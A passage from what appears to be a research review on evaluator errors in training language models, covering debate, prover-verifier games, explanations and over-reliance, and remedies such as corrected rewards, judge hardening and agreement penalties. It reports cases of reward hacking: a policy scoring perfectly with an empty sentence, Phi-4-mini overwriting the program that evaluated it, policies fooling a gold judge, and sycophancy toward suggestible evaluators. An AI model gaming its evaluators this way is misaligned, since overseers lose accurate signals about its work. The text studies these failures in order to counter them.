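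The evidence linking persuasiveness to accuracy comes from the experiments with language-model judges. The human study shows that people judge better with a debate than with one adviser, but not that they judge better as debaters become more persuasive. The judges also depended on the quotation tool. Khan and colleagues note that without it, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a story that the judge couldn't check.

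The single adviser in this study had the same role as the policy in the disputed reading experiment, and Wen and colleagues fitted their task-specific reward model to the study's human verdicts.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared debates with single advisers on factual claims about COVID-19. The 68 participants either accepted mainstream scientific views of the disease or were sceptical of them. They judged each claim as true or false, discussed it with one or two GPT-4o advisers, and judged it again. Debates raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, whereas accuracy with a single adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

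The published session counts make it possible to calculate how a single adviser changed people's judgments:

| Adviser's position | Participants who agreed before | Participants who agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 84% |
| Wrong | 39% | 63% |

One adviser made people about 22 points more likely to accept a correct position and 23 points more likely to accept a wrong one. The final figures are close to those of the smooth style, but J hardly changed here (from 0.23 to 0.21) because the participants were already poor judges of these claims. A developer who looked only at sessions with a correct adviser would have seen a large improvement.

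Debate outperformed a single adviser by 15.2 points among participants with mainstream views. Among sceptical participants the advantage was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant, so the benefit may depend on what people already believe.

The effect may also depend on the procedure. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) applied the same kind of optimization to models that work through a disagreement together, and the judge's accuracy hardly improved. In some cases, actions that led towards the truth became better calibrated while misleading ones became worse calibrated, and the two changes largely cancelled out. The optimization was also weaker, choosing from at most four arguments, so stronger optimization might have a larger effect.

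### Training for answers that are easy to check

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI studied grade-school math problems, where a program can check the final answer. They first trained a model with a reward only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

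The checker in this experiment made essentially no mistakes, and no human evaluator took part in the training. People still became worse at judging the model's work, because the reward depended only on the final answer and training could change the rest of the solution. So removing evaluator errors from training doesn't guarantee that people will make fewer errors when they judge the trained model's work.

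Kirchner and colleagues then tried to preserve legibility through a game between a *prover*, which writes solutions, and a smaller model called the *verifier*, which scores how convincing they are. They define a solution method as checkable if it has two properties:

- *Completeness*: the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them.
- *Soundness*: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, including those from a prover of the same kind that is trying to fool it.

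The worry behind the luck view is that approval of a correct solution means little if a similar model could have won approval for a wrong one. Soundness turns this worry into a condition researchers can test, at least approximately.

To approach this standard, they trained one prover in two roles, rewarding it for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the *helpful* role and with incorrect solutions in the *sneaky* role. They then trained a new verifier on solutions from the earlier rounds, which taught it to recognise the sneaky prover's tricks, and repeated the process.

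Over successive rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and contractors judged its solutions faster and more correctly. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the starting model's and much more often correct. The sneaky prover's solutions became harder for people to judge, as their mistakes became fewer and subtler. The human result for the sneaky prover comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed.

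They also tested a reward for convincing the verifier regardless of whether the solution was correct, which is closer to ordinary training on a reward model's scores. In each round, the prover eventually exploited the verifier, and the researchers stopped training when its accuracy fell below 20%. Repeating the process generally made the verifiers harder to exploit, but contractors didn't become significantly better at judging the solutions. This comparison also comes from a flawed pilot.

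Another variant rewarded the prover for being convincing only if its solution fitted its role, meaning correct when helpful and incorrect when sneaky. This resembles the developer's remedy of rewarding approval only when the answer is correct. The variant worked less well, and the sneaky prover did not consistently need more training to fool each new verifier. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles settled on different styles, so that the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. If so, a verifier can have a high J on the answers it was trained on and still be easy to fool once wrong answers are written in the style of correct ones.

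Checkability came with lower accuracy, an effect called the *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at about 60%, compared with about 80% for the model trained only for correctness. They argue that correctness shouldn't be part of the definition of checkability, because a model can get some problems wrong while giving sound, checkable solutions to others.

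Their method separates the two goals. A *solver* first learns to find correct answers, and a *translator* then rewrites its solutions in a checkable form without changing the answer. The translator earns reward for a convincing rewrite if the solver was right and loses reward for one if the solver was wrong. This favours a style that makes correct answers look right and wrong answers look wrong, much like the open style.

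On 1,024 test problems, the solver was correct 57.0% of the time, the translated solutions 56.9%, and a prover trained with the original kind of game only 22.3%. This suggests that the tax is avoidable, but the test used small models on easy problems, and Kim and Lee didn't measure whether the translated solutions were easier for people to check.

### Do explanations help people reject wrong answers?

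Researchers who study how people use AI advice usually define *over-reliance* as accepting an AI system's incorrect output or handing it decisions that it shouldn't make, according to *Show me the evidence* (2026). Accepting incorrect output corresponds to a false positive. Explanations should make this less common, because they give people something to check.

Evaluators often fail to reject wrong explanations. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowdworkers checked factual claims with help from a language model and relied on it too much when its explanation was wrong. Later experiments measured acceptance of correct and wrong answers separately, so their results can be compared with the invented styles. The J values are calculated from the other columns.

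| Experiment | What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palod and colleagues | Answer only | 60% | 54% | 0.06 |
| | With arguments for the answer | 74% | 58% | 0.16 |
| | With the model's own reasoning | 75% | 54% | 0.21 |
| | With arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.21 |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Advice only | 70% | 60% | 0.10 |
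| | Advice with explanation | 75% | 62% | 0.12 |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance* | Prediction only | 63% | 73% | −0.10 |
| | With the model's explanation | 89% | 53% | 0.37 |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, high-school graduates judged a model's answers to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Most could follow an explanation but couldn't solve the problem themselves. Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations are persuasive without being informative, and that they raise *false trust*, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Their figures don't support the claim about false trust, which was highest, at 47.3%, when participants saw no explanation. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of correct answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by 4.

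Their data are too limited to settle the question. Each condition had 25 people who judged eight answers each, so chance alone could easily move J by 0.1. The clearest difference is that arguments on both sides lowered acceptance of wrong answers, while arguments on one side raised it slightly.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations made people more likely to follow correct advice but did not significantly change how often they overruled wrong advice. The paper warns against reading this as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

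*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a much better result on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The model's explanations increased agreement with its correct answers and helped people recover from its wrong ones, though participants with explanations still failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers. The table counts every failure to recover as accepting the wrong answer, which may overstate acceptance if some people switched to a different wrong answer.

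A plausible reason for the difference is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can test each step of an explanation. The participants in the engineering experiment lacked the physics and mathematics to do this. Sources might similarly help readers check answers to factual questions. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations alone increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, but clickable sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones. Inconsistencies within an explanation also reduced reliance on wrong answers when people noticed them. Training that made explanations more consistent could therefore remove a useful warning sign unless it also made the answers more accurate.

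### Rational persuasion and manipulation

Many philosophers distinguish rational persuasion, which gives people reasons they can weigh, from manipulation, which bypasses or undermines their reasoning. An argument for 46 that a rater can follow step by step is rational persuasion. Telling her that anyone intelligent would see that the answer is 46 is closer to manipulation, even though the answer is correct. A rater persuaded in the second way therefore has a reason to object to her approval, although it is harmless on the verdict view.

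One difficulty in applying the distinction to a policy is that persuasion may require intention. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes persuasion as an intentional, uncoerced form of influence that usually works through language. A policy shaped by selection alone need not have any such intention, so for a policy the distinction has to depend on how the response affects the reader.

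Marusich and colleagues call their explanations *good-faith* because each one argued for the model's actual prediction, unlike adversarial explanations, which aim to deceive or manipulate. They showed 320 people a model's predictions about whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Some people saw only the prediction, while others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

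The explanations didn't significantly change the accuracy of people's decisions, but people followed the model more often, especially after neutral explanations. An exploratory analysis suggests that reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones. Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, so missing feedback doesn't explain the lack of improvement. The extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

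So an explanation can be in good faith and still lead people to follow wrong predictions. Good faith is about how the explanation relates to the model's prediction, while the style view is about how it affects the reader's ability to judge. A policy could also manipulate raters and still make their verdicts more accurate. If it flattered them only when its answer was correct, flattery would become a sign of correctness. A company might still reasonably forbid this because it is manipulative.

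The line between giving reasons and bypassing them isn't always clear. The phrase "without doubt" is informative only if the policy reserves it for answers backed by strong evidence, and someone reading a single answer can't tell whether the policy does that or writes it everywhere.

### How well each view holds up

The verdict view is right about the single case. If the standard is correct answers, approving 46 is not an error, and calling it one would make it impossible to say what a correct verdict is. The best objection is that a model learns from more than whether its answer was correct. In Kirchner and colleagues' first experiment, every reward was essentially correct, but training produced a model whose work people could no longer judge. A defender of the verdict view can accept this, because the view concerns only whether an error occurred, not which habits a correct verdict reinforces.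 But then a developer can't rely on it to decide which correct answers are safe to reward.

The luck view explains why an approval based on charm seems worse than one based on understanding. Its main weakness is the phrase "the same presentation". A confident tone can accompany 48 as easily as 46, but a complete derivation of 46 can't be attached to 48 unless at least one step is changed into a mistake. The rater's approval of 46 was partly lucky if she would have missed that mistake, and not lucky otherwise. So whether an approval was lucky depends on how she would have judged a response that nobody wrote, which is why the shares calculated for the three styles needed an extra assumption. Experimenters can test this across many answers by planting mistakes in them, but they can't test it for a single verdict.

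The style view avoids this problem because approval rates are measurable, and it fits the causal definition used earlier. Approving a correct answer written in the smooth style is not an induced error, but the style can induce errors on other answers by making false positives more likely. The strongest objection is that a style's J depends on the task and the evaluators. Khan and colleagues found that optimizing for persuasion helped judges in debates and misled them in consultancies, and explanations that helped people with LSAT questions might do little for people taking an engineering exam. A J measured with experts may not apply to hurried raters.

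It may not last either. If a developer finds that the open style helps raters and trains the policy to use it, the policy might learn to write wrong answers that look just as open, with the mistake hidden in a step that readers rarely check. The sneaky prover learned something like this. Soundness is a stricter test because it covers wrong answers that a similar model could produce with effort, as well as those the policy produces now. Kirchner and colleagues could only approximate this test by training several kinds of attacker, and they warn that their attacks were far from complete.

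## How can each kind of error be detected and reduced?

An evaluator that works well at the start of training may work badly by the end, because its error rates can depend on what the policy writes. Developers therefore need to keep measuring its errors throughout training. They also need to know whether the policy is causing those errors, because a correction designed for misclicks can make persuasive wrong answers more common.

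### Measuring errors on the policy's own answers

The basic test is to sample answers from the policy and compare the evaluator's verdicts with a trusted checker's. Running this test before and after training shows whether the error rates have changed. The false positive and false negative rates need separate estimates, because the overall error rate also depends on how often the policy is right.

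Measuring the false positive rate takes a lot of checking when the policy is good, because the rate is calculated only from wrong answers. With 100 wrong answers, an estimate of 30% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. If the policy is right 90% of the time, the trusted checker has to mark about 1,000 answers to find 100 wrong ones.

An evaluator's error rates can change for reasons other than the policy's way of writing. Gupta and Joshi cite an evaluator that rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Its overall false negative rate would rise as a policy began to solve hard problems, even if the policy wrote exactly as before. Developers can remove most of this effect by comparing the old and new policies on problems that both got wrong, or that both got right. Wen and colleagues calculated their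 false positive rates this way.

Cai and colleagues suggest checking whether superficial cues predict the evaluator's verdicts, a warning sign that takes less work to test for. A developer could take answers of the same correctness and try to predict the verdicts from the answers' length, tone and layout. Accurate predictions would suggest that the errors depend on presentation, but the developer could confirm this only by changing the presentation.

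### Rewording the answers

A developer can run that causal test by rewording the trained policy's answers neutrally and scoring them again. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Under Attack* with process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only its final answer.

Researchers used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, with a process reward model's score as the only reward. The score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never passed 4%. They then had the policy solve problems from the following year's competition and reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics.

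| Solutions scored | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, after rewording | 0.472 |

Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 (43%) of this gain, so that part depended on the wording alone. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the remaining 57% to content. But accuracy stayed close to zero, so most of that was probably undeserved too, a reward for elaborate steps that looked like mathematics but did not lead to a solution.

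The same test would probably have found nothing before training. Rewording ordinary solutions changed the scores from a larger version of this reward model by only 0.02 on average. The result comes from one reward model and one small policy, and a comparison with reworded solutions from the starting policy would have strengthened it.

Rewording can also miss an exploit completely. A different process reward model in the study checked for wrong steps and used the lowest step score as the total. Within 100 training steps, the policy had learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem. Accuracy fell to 0%, but the sentence got a perfect score because it contained no mathematics and therefore no mistake, and rewording it would not change that.

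### Comparing with a better-informed evaluator

For the many tasks that have no answer key, developers can compare the evaluator with a slower one that has more time or information, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with their panel of three frontier models. To check human raters, an expert could spend an hour with the sources and the complete log on a random sample of the answers that the raters had judged in three minutes.

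This comparison measures the evaluator's errors only if the reference is right, and a policy can fool the reference as well. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained with reasoning judges also fooled the "gold" judge used as the reference. On a creative-writing test, the policy's answers reached a win rate of 89.6%, although nobody had trained the policy against the gold judge. If two judges share a weakness, answers that exploit it will fool both, and the judges' agreement will look like evidence of quality.

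A reference for checking an evaluator is more useful if its mistakes have different causes from the evaluator's. Examples are a program that runs the code, a user's experience some weeks later, or a set of answers in which researchers have planted mistakes. Developers also need to keep the reference out of the reward, because a policy trained on its verdicts may learn to fool it.

Another option is to look for signs of exploitation without judging quality. Gupta and Joshi report that an auditing agent, which did not see the judge, flagged all six runs in which Wang, Hao and colleagues' policies had exploited a planted flaw. Detection was harder with coding agents. In one study, a language model's detection score (macro-F1, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when the model compared ten transcripts at once, but stayed between 0 and 0.4 for exploits classed as semantic.

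### What studies should report

In a 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi found that studies rarely describe their evaluators well enough for others to reproduce the errors. They propose a reporting protocol, condensed here with an example of why each part matters.

| Subject | What to report | Example of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Version, settings, how it extracts answers, length limits, and the grader for the final test | Two configurations of one checker disagreed on 49.9% of equivalent answers |
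| Errors | Both error rates, or J with an interval, on the policy's own answers at the start and end; the structure of the errors; attempts to fool a judge; invalid responses | A flaw that looks rare at the start can dominate by the end |
| Training | True reward beside training reward, final and best versions, success in one and in several attempts, several random seeds | Five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed |
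| Evaluation | Several model families, comparisons with random and format-only rewards, recent problems, results for each problem | Random rewards raised one model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, and correct rewards by 29.1 |
| Rewards without an answer key | How often the rewards are right, as well as the labels | In one study, 37% of the labels were right at first, but 92% of the rewards were |
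| Data | Checked answer keys, filtered training examples, published verdicts and code | 62% of one sample of database tasks had annotation errors |

The odd figures in the fifth row come from a method that treats the group's most common answer as correct. Even when that answer is wrong, most other wrong answers still correctly get zero reward because they don't match it.

The protocol covers automatic evaluators. A version for human raters would also need to specify how much time the raters had, what they could see and whether they had written the prompt themselves.

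### Repeated labels

The simplest remedy for misclicks is to have several raters judge the same answer. If each rater errs 20% of the time, independently of the others, the majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time with three raters and 5.8% with five. J rises from 0.6 with one rater to 0.79 with three and 0.88 with five.

Collecting three labels per answer may not be the best use of the money, which could instead pay for verdicts on new answers. Without a drift penalty, J mainly affects how fast the policy learns. A policy trained on single labels, with a J of 0.6, learns about three-quarters as fast as one trained on three labels per answer, with a J of 0.79. Tripling the number of labels for that gain is poor value unless answers are expensive to generate. With a drift penalty, J also affects the policy's final accuracy. In the ideal case, with a β of 3 and a policy that starts out correct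 half the time, accuracy ends at 86% with single labels and 91% with three per answer.

Repeating ratings doesn't reduce errors that raters share. If a confident tone fools each rater, it also fools the majority. Language-model judges share many errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges carried about as much information as two independent votes. By comparison, nine independent judges, each with an error rate of 20%, would have a majority error rate of 2%.

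### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often the evaluator errs, they can adjust the rewards. Cai and colleagues use the relation between expected evaluator reward and true reward in reverse:

corrected reward = (evaluator reward − false positive rate) / J

With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, J is 0.7. An approved answer then counts as 1.29 and a rejected one as −0.14. Evaluators approve correct answers 80% of the time and wrong answers 10% of the time, so the corrected reward averages exactly 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. However, this *backward* correction produces rewards that are large in magnitude when J is small. With both error rates at 40%, the rewards are 3 and −2, and individual updates become erratic.

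Their *forward* correction needs only the false negative rate. It weights approved answers by that rate and rejected answers by that rate minus 1, which here gives 0.2 and −0.8. The weights then average zero for correct answers and −0.7 for wrong ones. On average, training therefore makes wrong answers less likely, and correct answers gain the probability that wrong ones lose.

The false negative rate can be estimated during training by sending a random 10% of rejected answers to a small second model. Suppose a checker approves 40 answers and rejects 60, and the second model overturns one of the six rejections it rechecks. The checker has then probably rejected about ten correct answers. If all 40 approvals were right, there were about 50 correct answers, so the false negative rate is about 20%.

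GRPO's usual scaling would cancel either correction, because it produces the same updates whatever two numbers stand for approval and rejection. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected numbers without this scaling. The corrections change how strongly training responds to each verdict, which Egashira and colleagues describe as effectively a change in learning rate. They can't identify which approvals were mistakes.

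In one test, Cai and colleagues made a simulated checker's errors depend on the answer's format. The checker approved 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of correct answers in ordinary formats and 45% of those in unusual formats. The table shows the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 20.3% |
| Uncorrected rewards | 17.6% |
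| Backward correction | 31.2% |
| Forward correction | 31.9% |

Gupta and Joshi give 20.4 for uncorrected training and 31.2 for the forward correction, perhaps from another version of the paper. In either version, the gain looks large partly because uncorrected training did so badly. J was positive for every format, so the theory of random errors predicts some improvement.

The gains were much smaller with a real rule-based checker. Across four models, the forward correction with estimated rates added between 1.4 and 2.4 points. In another simulation, uncorrected errors also made a small Llama model worse outside mathematics. Its score on a set of science questions fell from 73.9% to 43.9%, but with the forward correction it was 74.2%.

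### Repairing the checker and the answer key

Developers can also remove errors at their source. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, which found that 38.5% were correct. In the same study, having a small model recheck the rejections added 2.6 to 2.8 points and increased training time by 6%, but the study didn't report how often that model approved wrong answers.

Cai and colleagues used the same small model to overturn rejections, with no other correction, and did worse than the plain checker on three of four models. This may be because they rechecked only a tenth of the rejections, so equally good answers to the same problem received different rewards by chance.

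Gupta and Joshi report that the only remedy that worked for wrong entries in an answer key was rechecking entries one by one. For programming tasks, an audit of 16 sampled programs per task predicted which test suites would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the false positives.

### Why these corrections fail when the policy causes the errors

The problem appears in the earlier example of persuasive wrong answers, where the false positive rate was 27% at the start and J was 0.43. Applying the backward correction with these exact rates gives the following averages.

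| Answer | Evaluator reward | Corrected reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Wrong, persuasive | 0.90 | 1.47 | 0 |
| Wrong, plain | 0.20 | −0.16 | 0 |

The corrected rewards for wrong answers average zero, because there are nine plain wrong answers for each persuasive one. But the correction subtracts the same number from every reward and divides by the same J, so it can't change their order. Persuasive wrong answers still get higher rewards than correct ones, and the gap has grown from 0.20 to 0.47, so at the same β they would spread faster than without the correction. Updating the rates during training doesn't solve this either, because J shrinks towards zero as persuasive answers spread, and the formula divides by J.

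Cai and colleagues express the leftover error as a covariance, among answers of the same correctness, between the evaluator's verdicts and the direction in which each answer pushes the policy. The covariance is zero if the evaluator treats equally correct answers alike. It is generally nonzero if the evaluator gives a style undeserved approval. Cai and colleagues also recommend strengthening the evaluator.

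### Training the judge on its own failures

One way to strengthen a judge is to find wrong answers that fool it, label them as wrong and train the judge further on them. Gupta and Joshi report a test of this *hardening* in which researchers trained policies against the judge ten times with different random seeds. The average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and the median from 168 to 40. Hardening also prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives across two datasets.

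The hardened judges were still vulnerable, and a fresh search found new inputs that fooled them between 8.75% and 31% of the time. The study also used only one pairing of policy and judge, so a more capable policy might find inputs that the search missed.

A developer can instead rely less on a weak evaluator. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a policy exploited a process reward model that supplied its rewards. The policy didn't do this when the researchers used that model only on problems where every answer in the group had failed the ordinary check.

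### A trusted checker on some steps

A trusted checker may be too slow to use on every training step but practical to use on some. Egashira and colleagues tested this on their addition problems by alternating a flawed checker with a perfect one. Using the perfect checker on every tenth step turned a plateau into a delay. Where the flawed checker had caused a collapse, using the perfect one on every tenth step only slowed the collapse, and they had to use it on every second step to prevent it.

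In most cases the policy still learned the trigger, and the flawed checker's false positive rate rose to 100%. The policy combined the trigger with correct arithmetic. Because the flawed checker then approved every answer, it provided no training signal, and nearly all of the signal came from the perfect checker.

This suggests the remedy would take a lot of expert time. Each run had 500 steps with 256 answers per step, so the perfect checker marked about 12,800 answers on the sparse schedule and 64,000 on the dense one. An expert who needed ten minutes per answer would take more than 2,100 hours for the sparse schedule. The trigger habit also remains after training and could do harm on tasks the trusted checker never covered.

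### Penalizing the unwanted trait

If developers know which trait wins undeserved approval, they can subtract something from the reward whenever an answer has it. Shapira and colleagues calculate how much to subtract when an answer agrees with a user's false belief, using their earlier result on how a trait spreads:

penalty = (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if this is negative

Here m₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) over the starting policy's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. If every agreeing answer scores 1 and every correcting answer 0.6, the penalty is 0.4 at any β. If half of the correcting answers score 1.2 and the other half 0, their average is still 0.6, but the penalty is 0.23 at a β of 1. It is zero at a β of 5, because under that stronger pressure the best corrections already outweigh the agreeing answers without a penalty.

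With this penalty, training no longer makes agreement more common than it was in the starting policy. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all the policies that meet this condition, theirs is the closest to the one ordinary training would have produced. But the penalty doesn't reduce the sycophancy the starting policy already had, so if that policy agreed with 30% of false beliefs, the trained one may still do so.

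They describe their analysis of the remedy as theoretical, and cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection, which doesn't change the model. Developers would also need to recognise false beliefs in prompts and have a reliable detector of agreement. An answer can endorse a belief through which facts it includes, and a policy trained against the detector may learn forms of agreement that the detector misses.

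Training against sycophancy can also go wrong in ways unrelated to agreement. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) splits the reward into parts to reduce sycophancy and trains with GRPO. In the simplest version, the reward rose at first, but training soon became unstable and the responses became very short. Setting a minimum length stabilised training.

The penalty can also use the model's internal activity. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of programming tasks in which Phi-4-mini learned to overwrite the program that evaluated it. The researchers found an internal pattern that tracked this cheating, and reinforced answers less when they showed it. The cheating rate fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, while the share of problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. Suppressing the pattern while the model generated answers, without changing the training, left the cheating rate at 72.3%. The training method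 requires access to the model's internals, and the study covered one kind of exploit.

### Giving evaluators the missing evidence

When an evaluator makes errors because it lacks information, the remedy is to provide that information. In the installation example, recording every attempt would make hiding a failure pointless. A coding agent's evaluator could likewise receive the full test results directly from the test program instead of relying on the agent's summary.

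The best evidence from training is Chandna and colleagues' rerun of the disputed reading experiment, in which accuracy improved once the policy and the reward model both received the whole passage. The rerun doesn't show how much of the improvement came from giving the reward model the whole passage, because the policy also needed it to find the answer.

More evidence takes longer to read. A rater with three minutes may not open a log of 2,000 lines, and a policy that writes much of the log can hide a failure in it. The evidence therefore has to be short enough for the rater to read and outside the policy's control.

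### Applying less pressure

Developers can also stop optimizing before the policy fully exploits the evaluator. In the worked example with persuasive wrong answers, accuracy rose and then fell as optimization pressure increased, so a smaller β, a smaller N or an earlier stop would each have kept most of the accuracy gain.

To find when accuracy peaks during training, a developer needs some measure of the true reward, because the approval rate keeps rising after accuracy starts to fall. A small trusted sample taken at regular intervals would be enough, although its margin of error might hide the peak. Reducing optimization pressure also does not change the evaluator's preferences. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalizing the policy for drifting from its starting point did no better than stopping training early.

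This remedy conflicts with the one for random errors, such as misclicks. A policy trained on feedback that contains misclicks needs more steps, or a larger β, to reach the accuracy it would have had with a perfect evaluator. A developer who sees disappointing accuracy therefore needs to know which kind of error is responsible, because training harder helps against misclicks but makes persuasive wrong answers more common.

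### Telling the policy who is evaluating it

Another approach is to leave the evaluator's flaws in place and describe them to the policy. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add a description of the evaluator to each training prompt. At deployment, they replace it with a description of an ideal evaluator. They hope the policy will learn to agree with *suggestible* evaluators instead of with everyone.

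One experiment tested this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and one-digit sums. Each prompt contained a user's answer to a sum, and the model had to say whether it was correct. If the user was wrong, saying so earned 1 point, while agreeing earned a number between 0.5 and 1.5 representing the evaluator's suggestibility. If these numbers are spread evenly, agreeing with a wrong answer earns 1 point on average, the same as correcting it. A policy that doesn't know the evaluator's suggestibility therefore has no reason to check the sum.

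After training, the researchers described the evaluator as having a suggestibility of 0%, a level that the model had never seen.

| Training | Wrongly agreed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions shuffled at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

In the first row the two figures add up to almost 100%, so the model apparently called nearly every sum correct. Correct descriptions greatly improved the average, but the nine runs varied widely. In six, the model learned to respond to the description, and in the other three it stayed about as sycophantic as the original model.

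In another experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a Llama model on politically slanted articles, with or without a description of the slant, and then asked it for unbiased ones. The training used examples, without reinforcement learning. Even-handedness was 49.8% without descriptions and 64.8% with them, compared with 82.0% for the original model, which refused more requests. The descriptions prevented a little under half of the drop. The grader was a language model closely related to the one that wrote the training articles, and the researchers treat the result as only a rough indication.

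The method requires developers to describe the evaluator's flaws, so it can address a rater's known political views but not a weakness that nobody has noticed. It also teaches the model to behave differently for different evaluators. In the arithmetic test, the model's wrong agreement increased again as the description became more permissive, so anyone who can change the description can bring the sycophancy back.

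### Tests during training and tests on fixed outputs

A remedy that works on a fixed set of answers may fail once a policy trains against it. Tiwari and colleagues ran an automated search for text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The text it found raised one small process reward model's average score from 0.24 to 0.95, but lowered the scores given by the reward model that looked for wrong steps. However, after a policy had trained against this second model for fewer than 100 steps, the model gave a perfect score to a single empty sentence.

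Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or with a few models. No remedy in their survey has worked against random, systematic and exploitable errors together.

| Remedy | Aimed at | How researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated labels | exogenous errors | calculation above, assuming independent errors |
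| Correction for known error rates | exogenous errors | during training, but not against exploitable false positives |
| Rechecking rejected answers | false negatives | during training |
| Hardening a judge on its failures | induced errors | during training with one policy and judge; another version only on fixed outputs |
| Trusted checker on some steps | induced errors | during training, on sums with planted flaws |
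| Agreement penalty | induced errors | in theory, and by selecting among a fixed model's answers |
| Giving evaluators missing evidence | induced errors | during training, with a reward model and no people |
| Less optimization pressure | induced errors | during training, with a reward model standing in for the true reward |
| Describing the evaluator to the policy | induced errors | during training, on two small tasks |
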